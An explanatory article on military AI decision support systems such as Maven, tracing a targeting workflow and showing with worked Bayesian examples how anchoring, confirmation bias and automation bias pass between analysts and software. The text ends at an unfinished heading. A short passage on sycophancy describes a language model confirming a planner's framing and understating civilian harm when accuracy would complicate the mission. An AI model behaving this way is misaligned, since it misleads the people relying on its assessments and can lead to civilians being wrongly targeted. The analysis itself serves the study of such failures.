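# Human-machine teaming in military decision support: how cognitive biases pass between operator and system

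## What is a military decision support system, and where do people decide?

A military decision support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations that a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use such software for maintenance, supply and personnel as well as for fighting, but most of the argument concerns targeting, which means choosing what to strike and with what. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide targeting into designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving targets, and note that software can be used at every stage. They also warn that calling the software "support" assumes that it helps, which still needs to be shown.

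The operator is the analyst, staff officer or commander who uses the system's output. The operator's presence distinguishes decision support from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

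### One nomination, from sensor to approval

In this invented example, a staff is hunting mobile missile launchers, and one of its drones films a truck under some trees. All figures are illustrative. The steps below follow the workflow that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Some details come from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, and others from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

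| Step | Who or what judges | The judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Person | An intelligence officer chooses which valley to watch and what to look for. |
| 2. Detection | Software | An image recognition model draws a box round the truck and labels it "launcher", with a score of 0.87. |
| 3. Validation | Person | An analyst looks at the picture and keeps, changes or deletes the label. |
| 4. Fusion | Software | The system ties the truck to a radio signal from the same area and to a two-day-old satellite picture, as one object. |
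| 5. Nomination | Person | The analyst proposes the truck as a target. |
| 6. Ranking | Software | The system puts the truck ninth on a list of forty and estimates the harm a strike would do to civilians nearby. |
| 7. Vetting | Person | Intelligence staff test the evidence, and a legal adviser asks whether an attack would be lawful. |
| 8. Pairing | Software | The system ranks the aircraft and batteries that could hit the truck by time, distance and fuel. |
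| 9. Approval | Person | A commander approves, refuses or asks for more. |
| 10. Damage assessment | Both | Software sorts the pictures taken after the strike, and an analyst records what it hit. |

A person makes each change to the truck's status. An analyst turns it into a nomination (a proposal to treat an object or person as a target, before anyone has approved it), and a commander turns the nomination into an approved target. The usual official description, in which software proposes and a person decides, is therefore accurate but incomplete. The commander at step 9 sees a truck that software has already found, tied to other evidence, ranked and matched with a weapon. A launcher in the same valley that the model missed never reaches step 3, so nobody looks at it or decides to reject it. This is what Rosen and Anderson-Samways mean when they write that such systems structure the decision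 before the human enters it.

The machine's output also depends on human choices. People labelled the pictures used to train the model to recognise a launcher, set the minimum score for a box to appear, and decided that a two-day-old satellite picture was recent enough to count. For this reason, Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* against treating the machine's contribution as separate from human choices.

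Bode also describes the operator's position with three common terms. A person "in the loop" must authorise each attack. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that will fire unless they veto it in time. A system with the person "off the loop" needs neither authorisation nor supervision. Decision support puts the person in the loop by definition, but Bode objects that a person at the end of the process may have only a nominal role. The number of human steps can also shrink. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from talks with the company that its software can run so that a person only approves the target and the system completes the rest of the link from sensor to weapon.

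### The main kinds of system

Decision support is older than machine learning. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer can redo the calculation. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data. The path from input to output is often hard to follow, so an officer can usually check the answer only against other evidence.

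Step 2 uses image recognition. A model trained on labelled pictures marks objects in new ones and gives each object a score. It does best on scenes that resemble its training pictures. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Operators don't always notice when a model performs worse, though soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did when the weather changed and an algorithm's performance declined.

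Data fusion, at step 4, puts reports from different sensors on one map and works out which ones describe the same object. Its typical mistake is to join reports wrongly, for example by attributing the radio signal to the truck when it came from a nearby farmhouse. It can also double count, treating two reports that trace back to one informant as independent confirmation.

A third kind of system scores people. The model compares each person's records, such as phone contacts, movements and group memberships, with those of known members of an armed group, and gives a score for how similar they are. Someone then sets the score above which a person becomes a candidate target. Israel's Lavender, used in Gaza, is the best-known example. Checking the result is harder for an analyst than confirming that an object is a truck, because a picture seldom shows whether someone belongs to an armed group.

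Language models, the newest of these systems, search documents, summarise them and draft courses of action in reply to questions in ordinary words. Sources told the BBC that analysts fed imagery into language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and that officials often used the technology for the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). A commander who reads such a brief cannot see what it left out. The output depends heavily on how the operator words the question. Probasco and colleagues also worry that a single chat window that takes on any task encourages people to treat it as a companion and to use it for work nobody has tested it on.

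Decision support systems can also be grouped by use. Bode distinguishes descriptive uses (what is out there), predictive uses (what will happen) and prescriptive uses (what to do). Probasco and colleagues recommend being most suspicious of predictions, unless they rest on well-understood physics, as when predicting where a ballistic missile will land. An enemy brigade's next move is harder to predict because it depends on decisions people have not yet made.

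### Maven in 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines several of these kinds in one display. Project Maven began in 2017 to sort drone video by computer. CSIS distinguishes the wider programme, which includes the image recognition models, from the Smart System, where users see the models' output beside other intelligence. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown. Detections from satellite and drone pictures appear in yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or batteries within reach, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system can also list targets by type, rank them by importance, and turn damage reports into new target lists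 within minutes. Its language-model tools let users question documents they have uploaded and build their own assistants.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the system was in every combatant command by March, when the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a permanent budgeted programme. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that every Marine Corps command could have access from 1 October, and cites officials who say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

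The language model inside Maven has changed during the year. Anthropic's Claude had filled that role from late 2024 until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use. Accounts differ on when the change happened. A Pentagon official told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months before, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, while the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and still in use by the department at the end of that month. By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief was naming models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones, as the replacements, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. What operators had learned about when the old model went wrong may not hold for the new ones.

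A Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI does the first screening and flags "points of interest", and that people verify these and choose the targets. Palantir also says that humans select and approve targets, in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Both statements describe who has authority, but neither gives the share of nominations that people reject, which would give some idea of how closely they check. How closely people check is part of the dispute over the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour because people validate the software's labels. That would follow if they validate well, but CSIS offers no measurement of this.

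The best-known figure about Maven comes from an August 2024 brief, in which Probasco wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence was a series of exercises, which Probasco's team studied through interviews and one visit between June 2023 and February 2024. The brief publishes no data on the accuracy of the targets, but writers still repeat the comparison in 2026. Palantir's technology chief now makes the larger claim that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

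Four hours for 1,000 strikes would give the person checking them about 14 seconds each, though the company's figure may well leave out vetting. Army leaders in 2024 hoped for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 shared them evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. These figures measure only speed and headcount, so a cell could meet all of them and still choose the wrong targets.

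### Terms for evidence, error and reliance

How much should the box round the truck persuade anyone? The answer needs two quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that really are what the system is looking for. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 trucks use the roads of the district and 10 of them are launchers: the base rate is 1%. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the model boxes 80% of launchers and 4% of other trucks, a box has a likelihood ratio of 80/4, or 20. Multiplying the starting odds by that ratio gives the new odds:

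$$\frac{10}{990} \times 20 = \frac{200}{990}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 17\%.$$

Counting the boxes gives the same result. The model draws boxes around 8 launchers and about 40 other trucks, so about one box in six contains a launcher. The score of 0.87 on the screen does not contradict this, because a score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against conditions like those in the district.

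*Anchoring* occurs when a first value or answer influences later judgement more than it should as evidence. For example, an analyst who would have put the chance of a launcher at 30% from the picture alone says 75% after first seeing the model's output of 0.87. Some of that increase is reasonable, since the model's output is evidence, and the rest is anchoring.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, notice or weight evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. For example, an officer convinced that a valley hides launchers orders more pictures of a truck there and none of the building site that would explain its presence.

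*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. If a model's labels are nearly always right in open desert but right only half the time under tree cover, an analyst who routinely accepts them shows automation bias under tree cover but not in the desert. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when the staff strikes a fuel tanker that the model labelled a launcher. An *omission error* is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when an analyst ignores a real launcher on the video because the model drew no box around it.

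*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing of rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better. For example, a battery commander might ignore the system's warnings after one false alarm and rely on instinct, even though instinct is wrong more often than the system.

*Trust* is an attitude towards the system, and *reliance* is what the operator does with its advice. The two can easily differ. A watch officer with forty nominations to review in ten minutes may doubt the ranking but follow it anyway, while a colleague who trusts the system may check every entry because the regulations require it.

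Analysts may also pass on a system's output because they were ordered to. Suppose a unit's standing order requires analysts to send forward every object that scores above 0.8. An analyst who passes the tanker under that order is obeying, perhaps with private misgivings. A course on automation bias would change nothing, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the order. In a milder case, one official told Vincent of an edict to staff not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. That edict requires people to use AI but leaves them free to reject its answer. It is also a reason not to assume that all of Maven's 100,000 users trust it.

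*Calibrated reliance* means following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. The analyst does this by accepting desert labels at a glance and checking woodland labels by hand.

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with the views or expectations its user has shown. For example, a planner might type "confirm that this convoy is military" and get a confirmation, when a neutral question would have raised doubts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a more serious example, in which a system understates civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

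### Three routes for bias

These errors can pass between operator and system in either direction, and they can also go round.

| Route | What carries the error | In the case of the truck |
|---|---|---|
| System to operator | Labels, scores, rankings and summaries, and the absence of an alert | The analyst sees "launcher, 0.87" and reads a vague shape as a launch rail. |
| Operator to system | The choice of where to search, the cut-off score, the wording of a question | The officer watches only the suspected valley, so every detection comes from there. |
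| Round the loop | Stored verdicts, which later searches retrieve and later models learn from | The analyst's mistaken "confirmed launcher" becomes a record and a training label. |

The last route joins the other two. Suppose the truck was a tanker and the analyst kept the wrong label, "launcher". A model retrained on that label and enough others like it will give the next tanker a higher launcher score, and the next analyst will have more reason to agree. Even without retraining, a colleague who searches the database a week later finds a launcher recorded as confirmed in that valley and sends the drone back to look for more.

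## How does seeing the system's answer first change the operator's judgement?

The analyst who checks the truck at step 3 sees it already boxed and labelled "launcher", with a score of 0.87. The analyst therefore begins by asking whether it is a launcher, while a colleague given only the picture would ask what it is. A long shape on the truck's back then looks like a launch rail, and the analyst may never look for the hose fittings that would identify it as a fuel tanker. Because some details still don't fit, the analyst lowers the estimate from 87%, but stops at the first figure that seems plausible, say 75%. A colleague working upwards from 30% would also stop at the first plausible figure, which might be only 45%.

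Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use the term selective accessibility for the way analysts notice and use the evidence that fits the answer they have seen and leave out the rest. People also start from that answer and adjust too little, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Adjusting takes effort, and on one account people who stop early are reasonably trading accuracy for time.

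### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with a quantity called the *weight of advice*. A person gives an initial estimate, sees the advice and gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of a launcher at 40%, the system says 90%, and the analyst settles on 70%. The analyst has moved 30 points out of a possible 50, which gives the advice a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, and 1 means the analyst adopted it fully. A negative weight means the analyst moved away from the advice, as people may do with a source they distrust.

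People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the advice they are given. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight on advice was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Advice from AI can fall in the same range. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average of 0.38 for a company's AI system in a forecasting experiment. When participants saw a second AI recommendation beside the first, the two together carried 65% of the weight in the final forecast, and the participant's own view carried the rest. An analyst who sees a label, a fused track and a written summary on the screen is in a similar position, except that all three may come from one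 picture.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an old warning that a mean weight of 0.3 on the system's answer looks like compromise even if nobody compromised. The mean would also be 0.3 if three analysts in ten adopted every label and the other seven ignored every label. Every wrong label that reached one of those three would then go through.

The formula needs an initial judgement, and the workflow for the truck doesn't produce one. An analyst who says 70% after seeing the system's 90% has a weight of 0.6 if they would otherwise have said 40%, 0.2 if they would have said 65%, and 0 if they would have said 70% anyway. Nobody can recover the missing number afterwards. The share of labels that analysts confirm can't replace it, because analysts who agree with the system may have reached the same answer independently, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance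 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Agreement also doesn't show whether people were right to agree, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that counts of changed answers have the same limitation. Experimenters obtain the initial judgement by recording it before they show the advice, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did with West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They can also show the advice to only half the participants, which gives the average effect but not any one person's weight.

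Pathologists reading tissue slides do work fairly similar to that of military image analysts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its predictions influenced the experts' final estimates nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. Time pressure increased the model's influence, but the earlier estimates still had slightly more.

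The model's help made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, where the model's estimate also fell. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people seldom give the same visual estimate twice and the experts never repeated the task without the model.

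### Counting the label twice

The change in what the analyst notices is more harmful than it may seem, because the label then counts twice, once directly and once through the analyst's reading of the picture. In this invented example, other intelligence has already put the chance that the truck is a launcher at 50%, so the prior odds are 1. The analyst's own reading of the picture is evidence against a launcher, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, and the system's label is evidence for one, with a likelihood ratio of 4.

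| What the analyst does | Prior odds | Own reading | Label | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the label | 1 | 1/3 | none | 1/3 | 25% |
| Counts each piece of evidence once | 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 4/3 | 57% |
| Lets the label colour the reading | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |

The right answer is 57%. In the last row, the analyst has seen the label first, and the picture, which would otherwise have counted as evidence against a launcher, now seems neutral. The label multiplies the odds by 4 as evidence and by a further 3 because it changes how the analyst reads the picture, so it has the same effect as a label three times as strong.

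Rastogi and colleagues give a general formula for such errors, in which each ratio carries an exponent:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own reading})^{\alpha} \times (\text{system's output})^{\beta} \times (\text{prior odds})^{\gamma}$$

With all three exponents at 1, the person weighs everything correctly. A β above 1 represents anchoring, in which the person gives the system's output too much weight. Selective use of the evidence distorts α instead. In the example, the mistaken 80% could come from an α of 0 or from a β of about 1.8 with α still at 1. The two errors can't be told apart from the final figure, and they need different corrections. Telling the analyst that the system is less reliable than it looks would help with an inflated β, but it would not address an α of 0, because that analyst already gives the system's output the correct weight.

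The commander at step 9 is in an even worse position to judge. The file shows a detection and a human check that found no evidence against it. These look like two separate findings, even though the check added no information.

Multiplying the ratios to get 57% is correct only if the analyst and the model make their mistakes independently, as Rastogi and colleagues assume. Here both are looking at the same picture, and camouflage netting that misleads one may well mislead the other. To know how much the label should add, a staff would have to measure how often both are wrong together.

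### Experiments on order

Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, so someone who weighs evidence correctly should reach the same conclusion whatever order it comes in. If the order changes the conclusion, something other than the evidence is affecting their judgement.

The order in which operators see information can change their judgement. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) gave US Army Patriot officers the same information about aircraft in different sequences, using simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how the officers identified the aircraft and whether they chose to engage. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a summary of this line of research, reports the effect both in experienced officers working alone and in two-person teams.

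The earliest information did not always have the most influence. According to Adelman, this depends on whether the officer can explain away the latest information. In an invented example, an aircraft fails to answer an electronic friend-or-foe query and then enters a corridor reserved for friendly traffic. An officer who already thinks it hostile can suppose that the enemy has learned where the corridor is, and so keep that first impression. If the aircraft then sends a valid coded reply, the officer will find that much harder to explain away, and it may outweigh all the earlier information.

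Showing an image analyst the system's label first is risky in targeting, because the analyst can explain away much of the contrary evidence as deception. If the system labels an object a launcher, the analyst can attribute the lack of a visible rail to a tarpaulin, and its position beside a building site to an attempt to hide it.

While the Patriot experiments varied the order of facts, *First Impressions* (2026) varied whether shoppers read an AI-written summary before or after other users' reviews of a product. The shoppers' ratings followed the direction of the material more closely when the AI summary came first. The coefficients were 0.25 for attitude to the product and 0.22 for intention to buy, each roughly five times its standard error. The AI summary had more influence before the reviews than after them, while the users' reviews had the same influence in either position. Shoppers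 risk little and a rating has no right answer, so the size of the effect won't carry over to targeting. But the study separates the effect of position from the effect of content, which most studies of AI advice do not.

### Experiments on time

If people anchor partly because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should weaken the effect. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 people recruited online, who predicted whether school pupils would pass or fail a course. After 15 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 36 pupils with the AI's prediction on screen from the start, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight cases the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where participants knew enough to notice.

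On the reversed cases, people rejected the AI's answer 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they rejected it about 10% of the time, however long they had. The effect of the extra 15 seconds is uncertain, with a statistical range of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. For comparison, Palantir's claimed planning speed would leave about 14 seconds per strike.

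A second experiment, with 479 people, gave a less encouraging result. This time the participants could see three useful facts about each pupil that the AI lacked. One group worked alone with 25 seconds per case, and four groups saw the AI's prediction under different time rules. The table shows accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

| Group | Time on these cases | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
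|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, and told so | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Seeing a wrong answer from the AI lowered people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, even when they had as long to think as the group that didn't see it. Extra time alone recovered almost none of this loss. Telling people as well that the AI was unsure recovered about six points. Across all cases, accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including the people who worked alone, because the AI's right answers raised accuracy about as much as its wrong answers lowered it.

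Some of this effect may not be anchoring. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy in the second experiment was 60%. An answer from a source that is right 85% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, compared with about 1.6 for the participants' own judgement, which was right about 62% of the time. Participants who believed the stated figure should therefore have sided with the AI unless the evidence against it was unusually strong. The experiment shows convincingly that a wrong answer on the screen does harm, but it doesn't separate out the harm caused by the false accuracy figure. A unit would mislead its analysts in the same way if it quoted its model's accuracy in the desert to those working on woodland.

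### When the operator's figure anchors the model

The operator can also anchor the system. A language model computes its reply from all the text in the prompt, including any number the operator mentions in passing. If a planner gives the model a set of reports, asks how many launchers a brigade has left, and adds that the staff has been assuming twelve, the model's estimate may shift toward twelve.

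*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how numbers in the prompt changed the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. The effects were mostly consistent with anchoring but differed greatly between models. The most susceptible models, including Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, are small and old, so their results are weak evidence about whatever models Maven uses.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026) tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, and scored anchoring on an index where 0 means that the anchor made no difference and 1 means that the model in effect repeated it. The median was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have known. People score about 0.49. Telling the model which effect was being tested did not reduce the anchoring.

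Many operational questions resemble the invented ones, because no training text contains the number of launchers in a given valley this week. If the model would answer four from the reports alone and the planner's figure is twelve, an index of 0.95 would move its answer to 11.6. A human assistant with the typical index would say about eight. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate how far the model would move, since the reports give it some information. The test had so far covered only questions where the model had all the relevant information or none of it.

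Whether a model resists an anchor seems to depend more on its confidence than on whether it is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence gave way even when they had been accurate. A planner therefore can't treat a model's refusal to change its answer as a sign that the answer is correct. Numbers in a prompt can also affect tasks other than estimating quantities. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) concerns numbers in the prompt that distort how many errors a model reports finding in a text. An order to "find the four launchers in these reports" might similarly distort how many launchers a model reports.

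It is reasonable for the model to return the planner's own figure when it has no other information. But if the planner mistakes "about twelve" for an independent assessment, the planner counts the staff's assumption twice, once as an assumption and again as a model output that seems to confirm it.

### When moving towards the advice is right

A weight of 0.6 is not a fault in itself. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average is usually better than either, so a weight of 0.5 is about right, and by that standard the people in most of the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled took too little advice. More generally, when the errors are independent and neither side leans consistently high or low, the best weight depends on how large each side's errors usually are:

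$$\text{best weight} = \frac{(\text{operator's typical error})^2}{(\text{operator's typical error})^2 + (\text{system's typical error})^2}$$

The best weight for the system's answer is 0.8 if its typical error is half the analyst's, and 0.2 if it is twice the analyst's. The analyst who moved from 40% to 70% would have moved too little in the first case and far too much in the second. Anchoring is therefore easiest to demonstrate when the anchor carries no information, or when people give advice the same weight however accurate it is. Judgements that change with the order in which people see the same information are also good evidence of anchoring.

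The low weights in advice studies may understate how much targeting software influences analysts. Participants in those studies make their own estimate before they see any advice, and that estimate can also act as an anchor. The analyst at step 3 has no such estimate. The same person might give a label a weight of 0.35 in a laboratory and considerably more at work, but checking this at work would require recording their judgement before they see the label.

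Advice can also make decisions worse without any bias. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who updates correctly on the AI's advice and then decides how much more evidence is worth the effort to gather. Advice can be good enough to persuade that person to stop looking, but not accurate enough to replace what they would have found. This can lower the expected quality of the final decision when there are three or more possibilities, such as launcher, tanker or decoy. The paper proves that it cannot do so when there are only two, such as launcher or no launcher, given a standard assumption about the effort of searching.

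An analyst with 40 labels to clear may therefore have good reason to only glance at each one, and whoever set the workload has in effect chosen the error rate. The paper recommends tracking what people look at as well as what they decide. In the truck example, that would mean logging whether the analyst opened the two-day-old satellite picture before keeping the label.

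## How does an operator's hunch shape what the system returns?

In a hypothetical case, an analyst suspects a house in a civilian district and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. The analyst asks an AI system for evidence of this, and within seconds it returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, but the house may still be the wrong target. Andrew Moore, whom US Central Command hired in 2023 as its first adviser on AI, described this case in an interview in early November 2026, according to the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, which relays it from the Fars news agency. Moore had also founded an AI company, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* (2023), so he may have a commercial interest in what armed forces buy. Both Iranian outlets are close to the state and have reasons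 to publicise American mistakes, but the logic of a hypothetical case doesn't depend on who reports it.

In the scenario, the system collects whatever fits the analyst's suspicion and leaves out the rest, as the analyst asked, and nobody has to make anything up. People showed confirmation bias long before they had such tools, but the system removes the checks that came with going through files by hand, when an analyst would tire or run out of material and would come across some contrary items along the way.

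### The question and the sources

Tools that answer questions about a store of documents usually work in two steps. A search finds the passages closest to the query in wording or meaning, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages. If the query is about militia activity at a house, the search will rank a report of armed men in the street above an invoice from the tile shop on the ground floor. If the search leaves the invoice out, the model can't mention it, even if it summarizes the other passages without bias.

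The choice of sources can have the same effect. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, which models how people solve intelligence problems, notes that they might choose the kinds of intelligence they expect to reveal most about the hypothesis they already prefer. They may also count an item as support for that hypothesis alone when it supports another one too. Either a militia or a tiler would use a black pickup, just as the white car that US analysts followed in Kabul in 2021 suited an aid worker as well as a bomber. An analyst who searches phone intercepts and drone video but not the city's business register will find plenty about the truck but nothing linking it to a tiling business.

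### Ten items, or one item ten times

How far 15,000 supporting items should move the analyst depends largely on how many separate sources lie behind them. A smaller case shows why. All its figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative. The analyst starts with a probability of 5% that the house is a militia base, which means odds of 1 to 19. The search returns ten items, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten are independent, the ratios multiply:

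$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2^{10} = \frac{1024}{19}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 98\%.$$

If all ten repeat one informant's remark, only the first adds anything:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 2 = \frac{2}{19}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 9.5\%.$$

Most real files fall somewhere between the two.

| Independent sources behind the ten items | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/19 | 9.5% |
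| 2 | 4/19 | 17% |
| 3 | 8/19 | 30% |
| 5 | 32/19 | 63% |
| 10 | 1024/19 | 98% |

The calculation doesn't use the number of items, so the answer would still be 30% if 15,000 items came from three sources of this strength.

Reports that repeat a single source rarely look like copies. One informant's remark may appear in a field report, in the daily summary that quotes the report, in a translation, and in a language model's digest of all three, each with its own date and reference number. Young Journalists Club makes a similar point about the 15,000 items, many of which might rest on one original source or on inferences that depend on one another. False reports multiply in the same way. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes one about nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship, which AI helped to produce and which circulated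 across the US military in spring 2026.

Distinct items can still depend on the same weak link. Suppose the 15,000 items are calls and messages from one militia member's phone, and the method that linked the phone to this house wrongly makes such a link for one ordinary house in 20. An ordinary house then has a 5% chance of acquiring the whole file. The file's likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20, which raises the analyst's estimate from 5% to at most 51%, whether the phone made 15 calls or 15,000. An analyst with an hour for this file should spend it checking the link between phone and house rather than the calls.

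### True items from a one-sided search

Even if all the items are true and independent, they may carry little weight, because the analyst asked only for support. Ordinary houses also have visitors, vehicles and phones, and a system that searches enough records about them will find thousands that fit a suspicion. If a search would return at least 15,000 items for 90% of bases and 60% of ordinary houses, the result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It should raise the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 7%.

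The evidence a search leaves out can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the system checks for 20 signs, such as visits at night or calls to a known number. Each sign is present at 60% of bases and 30% of ordinary houses, independently of the others. The presence of a sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 (60/30), and its absence has a ratio of 4/7 (40/70). At this house, the system finds eight signs and confirms that the other twelve are absent.

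| What reaches the analyst | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eight signs found | 1/19 × 2⁸ | 93% |
| All twenty results | 1/19 × 2⁸ × (4/7)¹² | 1.6% |

Each of the eight items is true and favours the suspicion. But a base would typically show twelve of the signs and an ordinary house six, so a house with eight looks more like an ordinary house. The full result should leave the analyst less suspicious than before the search. An analyst who saw only the signs found would put the chance of a base at 77% even for an ordinary house with the typical six.

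A missing sign is evidence only if the system could have detected it. If no drone watched the house after dark, the lack of recorded night visits is not evidence that there were none.

A careful analyst would discount a file that they had asked to be one-sided. The commander at the end of the process is less able to do so, because the file may arrive without the question that produced it. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns of the same danger for heads of government, since AI could repeat their own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis.

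### Where the threshold sits and when the search stops

An officer who is sure that a valley hides launchers may lower the score at which the image recognition model draws a box. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 trucks, the model boxed 8 of the 10 launchers and about 40 other trucks. Suppose a lower cut-off catches 9 launchers, but also 15% of the other trucks, or about 149. The officer now sees 158 boxes instead of 48, so the valley seems to hold more than three times as many launchers. Only one of the added boxes contains a launcher, and the share of all boxes that contain one has fallen from 17% to 6%.

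The lower cut-off may still be the right choice if missing a launcher would have serious consequences and someone has time to check the extra boxes. But it is a mistake to treat those boxes as support for the hunch that produced them. Demand for targets can also lower the cut-off. One person quoted by Defense One (2026) says that pressure to find more targets grows in every conflict, and that after about two weeks, as the prepared list runs down, people start demanding new ones.

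Stopping a search at the first welcome answer does harm when the analyst drops the other answers. An analyst who keeps every result and weighs each one correctly can stop at any point, because the odds already reflect everything found so far. If a question to the system gets a supportive answer for 60% of bases and 20% of ordinary houses, a supportive answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. An analyst who asks once and gets support should raise the probability that a house is a base from 5% to about 14%. If the analyst first got four unsupportive answers, rewording the question each time, each of those answers also counts, with a ratio of 40/80, or 1/2. The five answers together have a ratio of 3/16, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%, but a file that contains only the fifth answer looks the same as the file of an analyst who asked once.

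This treats the five answers as independent. But one model's answers to rewordings of the same question, about the same documents, would largely repeat each other, so together they would be weaker evidence.

### How analysts weigh contrary evidence

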